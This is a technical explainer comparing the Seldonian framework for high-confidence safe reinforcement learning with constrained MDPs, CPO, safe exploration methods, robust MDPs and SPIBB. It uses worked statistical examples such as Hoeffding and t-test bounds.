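# Philip S. Thomas's Seldonian approach compared with constrained MDPs and other safe reinforcement learning methods

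## What does a Seldonian algorithm guarantee, and how does its safety test work?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions, such as how much insulin to inject before each meal or which advertisement to show at each visit to a website. A policy is the decision rule, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities that govern which state comes next, and a reward at each step. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the episode's total reward, possibly with later rewards discounted. The usual goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

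In many applications a policy, called the behaviour policy, is already in use and has left a record of past episodes. A learning algorithm can search this record for a better policy, but nobody has run the policy it proposes, and a bad one could lose money or injure a patient. Philip S. Thomas, an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, designs algorithms that propose a new policy only if it passes a statistical test on past data, and otherwise return "No Solution Found" (NSF). *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, his 2015 doctoral dissertation, guarded against one kind of harm, an expected return below a baseline that the user sets. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues let users define harm themselves in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, and named the algorithms Seldonian after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

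### A constraint on the algorithm

In this framework an algorithm is a function a. It takes a data set D and returns a solution a(D), which in reinforcement learning is a policy. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, scaled so that g above zero means unacceptable, and a tolerated probability, δ. Each such pair is a behavioural constraint. The designer of the algorithm then faces what Thomas and colleagues call a Seldonian optimisation problem:

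maximise f(a) over all algorithms a under consideration,

subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every constraint i = 1, …, n.

Here f measures how useful the algorithm is, for instance by the expected return of the policies it produces. The data are the only source of randomness (any random numbers the algorithm needs count as part of D). The constraint therefore means that if one collected many complete data sets from the same source and ran the algorithm on each, at most about a fraction δ of the runs would produce an unacceptable policy.

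A user may define g so that a policy is acceptable when it harms at most one patient in a thousand. The tolerance δ is a separate limit on the probability that an unlucky data set leads the algorithm to return a policy that exceeds this harm rate. The guarantee applies to each constraint separately, so with two constraints at δ = 0.05, the probability of violating at least one can reach 0.10 unless the user combines both into a single g.

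The user only has to recognise a bad episode after it happens, for example by scoring it −1 and every other episode 0. They never have to know which policies are dangerous. The framework does not promise certainty. *AI Safety*, the UMass research group's own introduction, explains that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could not act at all.

The Seldonian approach constrains the algorithm, even though it is the policy that does the harm. Thomas and colleagues reject two simpler formulations. One is to search for the best policy θ subject to Pr(θ is safe) ≥ 1 − δ. But a given policy in a given environment is either safe or not, so that probability is always 0 or 1. The requirement therefore reduces to choosing a safe policy, which doesn't help because the user does not know which policies are safe.

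The other formulation accepts any policy that the data support as safe with confidence 1 − δ. When there is more than one policy to choose from, its error rate can exceed δ. Thomas shows why with an example of two bad policies. The algorithm tests both on the same data, using a test that wrongly passes each one with probability at most δ, and returns whichever one passes. A mistake on either policy is enough to produce a bad result, so the error rate can be as large as 2δ, or 0.10 where the user asked for 0.05. For a set Θ of possible policies, the error rate can reach min{1, δ|Θ|}. At δ = 0.05, this bound reaches 1 with twenty policies, and a search over the weights of a neural network covers far more than twenty.

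A constraint on a(D) closes this gap because it covers everything from receiving the data to returning a policy, including the search. It also moves work from the user to the designer, who must prove the inequality before anyone uses the algorithm. Finding the algorithm with the highest f is generally intractable, so Thomas and colleagues call any algorithm Seldonian if it satisfies its behavioural constraints, whatever its score on f. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the framework's first public version, already observed that most existing machine learning algorithms fit this broad definition in some form, so the term "Seldonian" means little unless g and δ are specified.

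### From data to a policy or to NSF

The usual way to meet the constraint is to choose a policy using one part of the data and test it on another. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) puts one fifth of the episodes into a training set and the rest into a test set. The algorithm uses the training set to choose one candidate policy, then tests only that candidate on the test set. Because there is only one test, the error rate stays at δ or below however the candidate was chosen, so any reinforcement learning method could supply it. In preliminary experiments without the split, Thomas found error rates well above the permitted level. He compares the mistake to forming a hypothesis from some data and then confirming it with the same data.

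A poorly chosen candidate will fail the safety test, which makes the algorithm useless but not unsafe. The policy with the highest estimated return is often a bad choice, since its estimate may rest on a few lucky episodes. The selection step therefore uses the training set to predict the bound that the safety test will produce, and picks the most promising policy among those predicted to pass. In the general-purpose algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, this prediction doubles the test's margin of error to guard against candidates that only just look good enough.

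The test has to judge the candidate from episodes that a different policy produced. This is off-policy evaluation, and the basic tool for it is importance sampling. Write β for the behaviour policy, π for the candidate, and R for the return of an episode with states s₁, …, s_T and actions a₁, …, a_T. The importance-weighted return of that episode is

R × [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)].

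If the behaviour policy chose each of three actions with probability 0.25 and the candidate would choose each with probability 0.5, the episode gets a weight of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The more likely an episode is under the candidate relative to the behaviour policy, the more it counts. The MDP's transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the full ratio and cancel, so the method needs no model of the environment. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every action the candidate might take. The same method estimates a cost when the episode's cost replaces R.

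An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Thomas gives an example on a four-by-four grid where the behaviour policy moves at random for up to 100 steps and returns lie between 0 and 1. Over 500,000 episodes, the weighted returns averaged 0.900, which matched the new policy's true expected return to three decimal places. But about 70% of them were close to zero, the largest was 68.3, and the largest value he could not rule out in advance was about 8.9 × 10⁵⁹. Many statistical bounds widen in proportion to the possible range of the data, so Thomas derived a new inequality that caps each weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true expected return. Its margin depends on the threshold instead of the largest possible value.

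The last step is to turn the estimates into a bound that holds with confidence 1 − δ. If the upper bound on g is at most zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns NSF. (In the 2015 work g is the baseline minus the expected return, so an upper bound on g and a lower bound on return come to the same thing.)

When the user has only a few candidates, the algorithm can test all of them on all of the data instead of splitting it, as long as it makes each test stricter. With l candidates, an error rate of δ/l per test keeps the total error rate at or below δ. Thomas and colleagues use a version of this in the reinforcement learning algorithm they test on simulated insulin dosing. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) likewise starts from a fixed list of policies, discards those whose bounds fail the safety test and returns the best of the rest. Splitting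 the data remains common when the search space is large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the split to language models, with the expected harmfulness of the generated responses as g.

Thomas and colleagues include NSF in the set of possible solutions and define g(NSF) to be at most zero, so returning it never counts as a violation. This makes sense when an existing policy can stay in place, but they concede that the formulation may not be viable where a new decision has to be made. NSF is also the right output when the constraints can't all be met, as with two definitions of fairness that no predictor can satisfy together. One drawback is that an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns NSF is Seldonian. Only the objective f, which should give such an algorithm a low score, counts against it.

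### A worked example

Suppose each episode has a cost of 1 if something bad happens and 0 if not. The user wants an expected cost of at most 0.10, so g is the expected cost minus 0.10, and sets δ = 0.05. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the candidate policy generated the test data, so every importance weight is 1. Of the 400 test episodes, 24 are bad, so the sample mean cost is 0.06.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true mean of

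sample mean + b √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of episodes and b is the range of the data, here 1. The margin is √(2.996 / 800), or about 0.061. The upper bound is therefore about 0.121, which is over the limit, and the algorithm returns NSF even though the observed cost is well under it. With 1,000 episodes and the same sample mean, the margin shrinks to 0.039, the bound falls to 0.099, and the candidate passes. The switch from NSF to a pass comes at 937 episodes.

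Student's t-test uses a different margin, (s / √m) × t, where s is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With 400 episodes, s is about 0.238 and t is about 1.65, so the margin is 0.020 and the bound is 0.080. The candidate therefore passes, although the same data led to NSF under Hoeffding's inequality.

The disadvantage of the t-test is that it does not strictly prove the guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of independent costs within the stated range, but the t-test is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which is never quite true for costs of 0 and 1. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee rests on a reasonable but false assumption like this one, and they insist that its designer state the assumption openly. The 2015 papers used "safe"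 and "semi-safe" for much the same distinction. Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms because exact bounds can require more data than anyone has, and because medical research routinely relies on approximate ones.

The approximation can make a test too cautious or not cautious enough. Thomas compared the methods on samples from a skewed distribution that resembles importance-weighted returns, with an allowed error rate of 5%. The exact bounds were so cautious that they never failed in a million trials. The t-test was also too cautious on small samples, but its error rate moved towards 5% as the samples grew. A bootstrap method, which estimates the distribution of the mean by resampling the data, had an error rate slightly above 5%.

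The t-test can be too lenient when harms are rare and data are limited. In a variant of the example, a candidate policy has a true mean cost of 0.12, which is over the limit, and is tested on 20 episodes. The probability that none of the 20 is bad is 0.88²⁰, or about 7.8%. When that happens, the sample standard deviation and the upper bound are both zero, so the policy passes. The test therefore accepts this unacceptable policy more often than the 5% the user allowed. On the same data, Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper bound of about 0.27, and the algorithm would return NSF.

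Even the exact bounds assume that the world does not change between the old episodes and the new ones. Thomas gives the examples of a robot whose parts have worn since it produced the data and bacteria that have become resistant to a drug. In such cases, a "Seldonian" guarantee is also approximate, whichever inequality it uses.

### What a returned policy does not tell you

A Seldonian algorithm guarantees that the probability of it returning an unacceptable policy is at most δ. Thomas warns that this does not mean a returned policy is acceptable with probability at least 1 − δ, and he gives a counterexample. Suppose an algorithm returns NSF ("No Solution Found") with probability 1 − δ, whatever the data, and some policy the rest of the time. If the user sets a baseline higher than the expected return of the best possible policy, every policy the algorithm returns is unacceptable. The algorithm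 still satisfies the constraint because it returns a policy with probability no greater than δ. With δ = 0.05, 1,000 data sets would yield about 950 NSFs and 50 policies, all below the baseline.

With confidence 1 − δ, the algorithm will return either NSF or an acceptable policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) instead says that the deployed policy satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − δ. That is true if "deployed" includes the old policy that stays in place after an NSF, and if the old policy is acceptable. The guarantee does not hold if we count only the runs that return a policy.

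Conservative policy iteration, an earlier method by Sham Kakade and John Langford, gives a stronger guarantee. If a policy is far enough from optimal, the method will, with high probability, change it and improve it. But this requires a lot of data. Thomas reports that, on a small grid problem, the method needed more episodes to make a single change than his own algorithms needed to come close to the best policy.

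The definition does limit the share of returned policies that are bad, though Thomas does not state it this way. That share is at most δ divided by the probability that the algorithm returns a policy. At δ = 0.05, the limit is about 5% if the algorithm returns a policy for nearly every data set, 10% if it returns one for half of them, and 100% if it returns one for only a twentieth, as in the counterexample. Anyone who wants to treat δ as the error rate among returned policies therefore has to find out how often the algorithm returns NSF on the same kind of data.

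## How does this differ from constrained MDPs and safe exploration?

Long before the first Seldonian papers, researchers limited harm in reinforcement learning by adding a cost to the MDP. In a constrained MDP (CMDP), each step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the user sets a limit d on the expected total cost. Write J_r(π) for the expected return of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to

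maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A delivery robot, for example, might earn a reward for each parcel and incur a cost for each collision. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit. If the number of states is finite and the user knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within the limits. Without that knowledge, the algorithm has to estimate both the return and the cost from samples, and its estimates can be wrong.

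### How CMDP algorithms learn

A common approach turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the size of the penalty during learning. The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as the price of one unit of cost. After each improvement to the policy, the algorithm updates the price:

λ ← max{0, λ + α (J_c(π) − d)},

where α sets the speed of adjustment. If d is 0.10, the current policy costs 0.30 and α is 5, then λ rises by 1. The price goes up while the policy is over the limit and comes down once the policy is under it.

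This process can converge to a policy that meets the limit, but the policies along the way may break it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded simulated robots for running in a wide circle and imposed a cost for leaving a narrower safe area. The Lagrangian method kept a four-legged robot roughly within the limit for about 350 iterations. Then the robot learned to run, and its costs rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) made the method more stable by adjusting λ based on the current violation's size and rate of change, as well as on past violations.

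Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, aims to keep every policy's cost within or close to the limit throughout training. Each round, it runs the current policy, π_k, and uses the data to choose the next policy, π_{k+1}, from those that behave similarly. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ, must not exceed a step size η. (The CPO paper calls this δ, but it is unrelated to the δ of a behavioural constraint.) Among these nearby policies, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is at most d. The predictions assume that the new policy will visit the same states as often as the old one did, which is nearly true if the step is small.

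Because the assumption is not exactly true, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on its cost:

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2η) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later costs, and ε_c is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one action and then returning to the old one. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε_c. If each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless ε_c is below about 0.07.

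The bound also assumes that CPO knows the quantities in each update and solves it exactly. The practical version estimates them from a sample of episodes and solves a simpler problem with a linear objective and cost. It then shortens the step until the sample estimates meet the limit. If errors have pushed the policy over the limit and the simpler problem has no solution, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost. As a further precaution, Achiam and colleagues add to the cost a learned prediction of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state.

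In the CPO paper's experiments, the algorithm approximately enforced the limit on every task, but its theorem does not give the probability that a policy trained on a finite sample satisfies J_c(π) ≤ d.

### The same limit as a behavioural constraint

A CMDP limit is easy to rewrite in Seldonian form. If the user sets g(π) = J_c(π) − d, then g is above zero exactly when the policy exceeds the limit. The behavioural constraint becomes

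Pr(J_c(a(D)) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

Thomas and colleagues do not make this comparison in their 2019 paper. Their survey of existing remedies never names CMDPs, and their bibliography includes neither CPO nor Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, a standard reference. The closest they come is a remark on *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, a 2019 paper by Le, Voloshin and Yue, which they class as a method with hard constraints. Under the definitions, though, a limit on expected cost can be a constraint in either framework. The Seldonian version adds a stated level of confidence, based on a finite data set, that the limit is met, and the option of returning NSF when the data cannot support that confidence.

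The earlier example, with a limit of 0.10 on the expected cost, shows how much this matters. Suppose each candidate policy is tested on 100 episodes, each with a cost of 0 or 1. A policy with a true expected cost of 0.11 should fail, and one with a true expected cost of 0.06 should pass. For both policies, the table compares the two safety tests at δ = 0.05 with a simple rule that accepts any policy whose sample mean cost is at most 0.10.

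| Rule | Probability of accepting a policy with true cost 0.11 | Probability of accepting a policy with true cost 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean at most 0.10 | 45% | 96% |
| t-test | 6.7% | 61% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0% | 0% |

The simple rule passes a policy with up to ten bad episodes, and the t-test passes one with up to six. The t-test's error rate still exceeds the 5% the user allowed, because its normality assumption holds only approximately here. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.122 to the sample mean, so it would reject even a policy with no bad episodes. It needs at least 150 episodes to pass any policy.

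More data reduces the simple rule's errors, but slowly. With 1,000 episodes, it would still accept the policy with a true cost of 0.11 about 17% of the time. No matter how many episodes it uses, some policy just over the limit would pass about half the time. A Seldonian algorithm has to keep its error rate at or below δ for these borderline policies too, which is why it rejects so many good policies when it has little data.

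CMDP algorithms do not use exactly this rule, but CPO's last check is similar. CPO accepts a step when the sample estimates meet the limit, and it computes those estimates from the same episodes it used to choose the step. Seldonian algorithms split their data to avoid the false confidence that this reuse can cause.

The two approaches also gather evidence differently. CPO runs each new policy before computing the next, partly because Achiam and colleagues wanted to avoid off-policy evaluation, which they describe as challenging. The Seldonian algorithms described so far need off-policy evaluation because they must judge a policy that nobody has run. A designer could still combine the approaches by using a Lagrangian method to choose the candidate for the safety test. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) provides high-confidence guarantees for several objectives at once in a different way. In MDPs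 with finitely many states, it limits the search to policies whose improvement can be estimated accurately from the data, and it constrains each objective separately.

### What the user has to know in advance

Thomas and colleagues object to existing ways of limiting harm mainly because these methods require knowledge that users rarely have. With a hard constraint, the user specifies a set of safe policies, and the algorithm can choose only from that set. But someone training a neural network to control a robot cannot tell which network weights would lead the robot to injure a person. Thomas and colleagues accept that hard constraints work when the user knows the problem in detail. In his dissertation, Thomas gives the example of PID controllers, the most widely used controllers in industry. With an approximate model of the system, engineers can work out which settings keep the controller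 stable and let a learning algorithm search only among those.

A soft constraint, or penalty, requires the user to choose λ. Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a regression problem in which an algorithm predicts job applicants' aptitudes from their résumé scores, using data on 1,000 past applicants from two groups. Aptitudes mostly lie between −3 and 3. Ordinary least-squares regression overestimates one group and underestimates the other, and the difference between their average errors is about 0.67. More data does not help, because the line with the smallest squared error is unfair by this measure.

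One remedy is to add a penalty of λ times the absolute difference. To bring the average difference below 0.1, λ has to be about 4.9. Thomas and colleagues found this value by averaging results over 1,000 fresh training sets for each λ they tried, or a million simulated applicants per λ. A user with only one set of 1,000 applicants could not do this. Even a well-chosen λ controls only the average result, so an unlucky data set can still produce an unfair predictor. Users of their own algorithm instead choose the largest acceptable difference, which is in the same units as the prediction errors and can be chosen without analyzing data.

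This objection applies less to CMDPs than to fixed penalties, because the user of a CMDP also sets a limit in meaningful units, and a Lagrangian method tunes λ automatically. Achiam and colleagues make much the same complaint about fixed penalties. When they trained the four-legged robot with a penalty of 1, it earned high rewards but incurred very high constraint costs. With a penalty of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Thomas and colleagues write that an algorithm would be an instance of their approach if it tuned λ from the data and used finite-sample bounds to give the user confidence in the result. An ordinary Lagrangian method tunes λ but doesn't provide those bounds.

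Chance constraints look most like behavioural constraints. They require a solution θ to satisfy

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where W is random and could stand for the environment that a robot will face. The probability here is about what will happen to a fixed solution, whereas in a behavioural constraint it is about which data set the algorithm happens to receive. To check a chance constraint directly, the user needs to know the distribution of W. Some variants need only a set of possible distributions or a supply of samples, but Thomas and colleagues find that these usually assume a convex problem or a particular family of distributions. To their knowledge, none can handle the job-applicant example.

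The two kinds of probability can appear together. If W is the next patient, the earlier limit of one harmed patient in a thousand is a chance constraint on the policy, and the user's δ is a separate limit on the algorithm.

### Safety while learning

Safe exploration means limiting the harm an algorithm does while gathering data, whereas everything above concerns the policy it returns. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe deployment, which means ensuring that the final policy meets its specification before anyone uses it. By this definition, the Seldonian algorithms described so far provide safe deployment, but they cannot control harm that occurred while an earlier policy was producing their data. CMDP methods are also used for safe exploration, and Achiam proposes constrained reinforcement learning as its standard formalism.

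Control engineers often mark some states as forbidden, such as those in which a drone is about to hit the ground. Anayo Akametalu and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2014. It analyzes which states the system can reach and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Thomas and colleagues count such methods as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian because the methods keep the system out of forbidden states with high probability. They add that these methods need at least some prior knowledge of the system's dynamics.

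In his dissertation, Thomas compares his methods with control-theoretic ones. Control-theoretic methods typically assume a lot about how the system moves from state to state, for instance that a differential equation describes it or that an approximate model has a known maximum error. His methods assume little and do not model the transitions, which he calls "both a benefit and a hindrance". This lets them work where people are part of the environment, as in online advertising, since human behaviour is hard to model. But he says that where the dynamics are known, control-theoretic methods may need less data to find a good policy that is also safe.

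Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, present an algorithm that tunes the settings of a robot's controller by trying them on the real robot, without a model of the dynamics. The user supplies at least one setting already known to be safe, even if it performs poorly. After each trial, Gaussian processes estimate how performance and each safety measure vary with the settings. The algorithm then tries only settings that it can infer to be safe with high probability. Each trial also provides information about similar settings, so the region that the algorithm considers safe can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues used it to tune the flight controller of a quadrotor drone.

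An earlier version of this algorithm, SafeOpt, treated safety as a minimum level of performance. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated safety from performance because a controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. Thomas and his co-authors made a similar change between 2015 and 2019. They note that the two groups worked independently, and they describe Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm as quasi-Seldonian.

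That label fits because the guarantee depends on how smoothly performance and safety vary with the settings. If safety changes more abruptly than the Gaussian process allows, a setting that looks safe may not be. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their guarantee under explicit assumptions, so one could argue that the algorithm is fully Seldonian for any problem that satisfies them. Thomas and colleagues reject this kind of argument when the assumptions may not hold for the problems people will use the algorithm on.

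The guarantee of Berkenkamp and colleagues covers the entire sequence of experiments, so in this respect it is stronger than that of a Seldonian algorithm that runs once on a fixed data set. If a user runs the Seldonian algorithm k times as new data arrive, each run has its own error probability of up to δ, and the probability of at least one unacceptable policy can reach min{1, kδ}. With δ = 0.05, it can reach 50% after ten runs. Thomas and colleagues leave a version with a single δ for all runs to future work and suggest confidence sequences, bounds that remain valid however often one checks them. Until then, a user who knows the number of runs in advance can divide δ among them, but the algorithm will return NSF more often.

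Berkenkamp and colleagues' method can find only the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. Curcio and colleagues add that Gaussian-process methods with rigorous guarantees have so far been limited to tuning a few parameters, and that versions for larger problems give up the guarantees.

### Certificates from a simulator

SMC-ES, an algorithm by Curcio and colleagues, offers a guarantee close to the Seldonian one for larger problems, but it needs a simulator. It randomly varies a neural network's weights and moves towards the variations that score well. It then tests the resulting policy in many simulated scenarios. If the policy violates its specification in any of them, the algorithm uses these failures to guide further training and tests again. If the policy passes, the algorithm certifies with confidence at least 1 − δ that the probability of a scenario in which the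 policy violates the specification is at most ε.

This has the same form as a behavioural constraint in which g is the probability of a violation minus ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 independent runs without a violation are enough to certify a single policy, because a policy with a violation rate above 1% would complete that many runs without a violation less than 5% of the time. A simulator can supply new runs for every attempt, so the designer can also make each test stricter to allow for repeated attempts.

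SMC-ES therefore brings safe reinforcement learning for complex robots closer to the kind of statistical guarantee that Thomas and his co-authors ask for. Curcio and colleagues tested it on standard simulated tasks, where its policies performed competitively with those of leading algorithms that offer no such certificate, although training took more computation. However, the certificate applies only to the simulator, so the true probability of a violation may exceed ε if real scenarios differ from the simulated ones. A Seldonian algorithm that learns from records of the real system avoids this source of error, but it is limited to the number of episodes in those records.

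## How does this differ from robust MDPs and baseline bootstrapping?

A simulator can be wrong about the real system, and so can a model that an algorithm estimates from data. A robust MDP allows for this by replacing the single model with a set Ξ of plausible models, each with its own transition probabilities. Write J(π, M) for the expected return of policy π in model M. The problem is to

maximise min J(π, M) over all policies π,

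where the minimum runs over every model M in Ξ. If Ξ contains the true environment, the chosen policy's real expected return cannot fall below this worst case.

Thomas and colleagues object to robust optimisation for the same reason they object to hard constraints, which is that it requires knowledge users often lack. To use a robust MDP, the user would need a small set of models that contains the true one. The set of all conceivable models would contain it, but every policy would then have such a bad worst case that the user could not choose between policies on that basis.

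An algorithm can instead estimate the set from data. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that data-driven robust optimisation has given high-probability guarantees, but only for convex constraints and for a range of objectives that excludes their own examples. For MDPs with finitely many states and actions, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build the set by counting. For each state s and action a, the observed frequencies of the next states serve as the estimate. The set then includes every model whose transition probabilities differ from the estimate, summed over next states, by at most

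e(s, a) = √(2 ln(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) / N(s, a)).

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the data, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ over data sets, the uncertainty set contains the true transition probabilities.

A robust MDP built this way offers the same kind of confidence as a Seldonian safety test. It also has the advantage that the algorithm can search for a policy and test it on the same data, because by definition the worst case is a lower bound for every policy at once when the set contains the true model. Its disadvantage is that it needs many visits to each state-action pair. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, twelve visits to a pair rule out nothing, because e is still above 2, the largest difference possible. Reducing e to 0.1 takes about 5,000 visits to each of the 100 pairs.

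Knowledge of the problem can reduce this burden. Petrik and colleagues tested their methods on the problem of buying and selling energy stored in a battery. Because they knew the physics of the battery, only the price was uncertain, so they had to estimate 10 price states instead of 1,000 state–action pairs.

### Improving on a baseline

The standard way to use a robust MDP for safe improvement is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return and replace the baseline with it only if that return is higher than the baseline's best-case return. Petrik and colleagues show that this test can reject a policy that is better than the baseline in every plausible model.

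In their example, the data determine what happens in one state but leave the outcome in another very uncertain. The baseline acts optimally in the uncertain state and slightly badly in the other. If the uncertain state turns out well, the best policy returns 11 and the baseline 10. If it turns out badly, they return −9 and −10. The best policy is better by 1 in both cases, but the standard test keeps the baseline because it compares the best policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best return, 10. When the uncertainty is large, the baseline can fail this test even when compared with itself.

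Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies in the same model and

maximise min [J(π, M) − J(π_b, M)] over all policies π,

where π_b is the baseline and the minimum again runs over Ξ. The baseline scores zero, so the best score is never negative. If the set contains the true model, the solution is at least as good as the baseline. The solution may have to choose actions at random. If one action gains 1 in the first of two plausible models and nothing in the second, and another action does the reverse, neither guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees a gain of ½.

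Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known for the general case. Petrik and colleagues' approximate algorithm assumes that the estimated transition probabilities are exact for the baseline's own actions. They argue that the data often come from running the baseline and so include many examples of its actions. In their grid experiment, the approximate algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, while trusting the estimated model outright could produce a policy much worse than the baseline.

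They aim their criticism of separate pessimistic and optimistic estimates partly at the 2015 paper on high confidence policy improvement, which Ghavamzadeh had written with Thomas. It applies less to the 2019 reinforcement learning algorithm, where g is the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the old one, so a single bound can cover the difference. They also criticize these methods for either adopting a whole new policy or changing nothing, even if the data support a change in only some states. This criticism applies to both the 2015 and 2019 methods.

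### Guarantees that the policy will improve

Conservative policy iteration is guaranteed to change and improve a policy that is far enough from optimal. It avoids returning "No Solution Found" (NSF) in that case by fixing the amount of data in advance. It runs the current policy for a set number of steps to find a new policy, then for a set number of episodes to test the new one, and repeats this until the test result meets its stopping condition. Thomas's algorithms use whatever data exist and may return NSF, however bad the current policy is.

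Kakade and Langford gave the required amounts of data only up to unstated constant factors. Thomas takes this as a sign that they did not intend anyone to run their method with enough data to guarantee improvement, and he calls his own comparison of data requirements unfair to their method. The method also must restart the environment from states drawn from a chosen distribution, which is impossible with a fixed set of records.

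Probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithms have a stronger guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, a PAC algorithm reaches an expected return within a chosen distance of the optimum after a number of steps that can be calculated in advance. That number grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but it can still be enormous. Thomas cites a 2012 algorithm that would need about 10¹⁷ steps on a grid similar to his four-by-four one. On his grid, his own methods find a high-confidence improvement after about 10³ steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an improved policy can still be far from optimal.

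Thomas renamed his method because of these stronger guarantees. He and his co-authors had first called it "high confidence policy improvement" (HCPI), but he decided that this name wrongly implied a high probability of improvement. He changed it to "safe policy improvement" because the algorithm only has to avoid returning a worse policy. Other researchers now use the new name for the whole family of methods and still call his HCPI.

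### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet Des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, offer a way to change only part of a policy. Their method, SPIBB, works in MDPs with finitely many states and actions:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the data.
2. Count how often each state–action pair appears, and mark the pairs that appear fewer than N_min times, a threshold the user sets.
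3. For each marked pair, copy the baseline's probability of taking that action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

The table shows step 4 for one state, using an example from Laroche and colleagues. It includes a relaxed version of SPIBB, which may lower the probability of a marked action but never raise it.

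| Action | Estimated value | Marked as rare? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | No | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 has the highest estimated value, so an ordinary algorithm would choose it every time. Neither version takes it more often than the baseline does, because the estimate is based on too few observations.

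Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return of the SPIBB policy is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) √(2 ln(2|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) / N_min) − (estimated improvement).

V_max is an upper bound on the size of the return, γ is the discount factor, and the estimated improvement is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. The theorem therefore allows a loss unless the estimated improvement exceeds the first term. In Seldonian terms, g is the baseline's expected return minus both the new policy's expected return and the tolerated loss.

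With practical thresholds, the limit on that loss can be too high to be useful. Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a grid with 25 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. With N_min = 20, one of the values they used, and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, although returns lie between 0 and 1. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar calculation for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall. This problem has 25 states and 5 actions, and N_min would have to be about 1.8 million to limit the loss to 8. Even a loss of 8 would be large, because it would reduce the baseline's score from 29.5 to 21.5, close to the 20.7 the boat earns by choosing actions at random.

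### SPIBB in experiments

Laroche and colleagues used their grid to compare SPIBB with a robust MDP, HCPI, and an algorithm that treats the estimated model as exact. Each move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time. The baseline had an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy had 0.6. They repeated the experiment 100,000 times with data sets of 10 to 10,000 episodes, and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1%.

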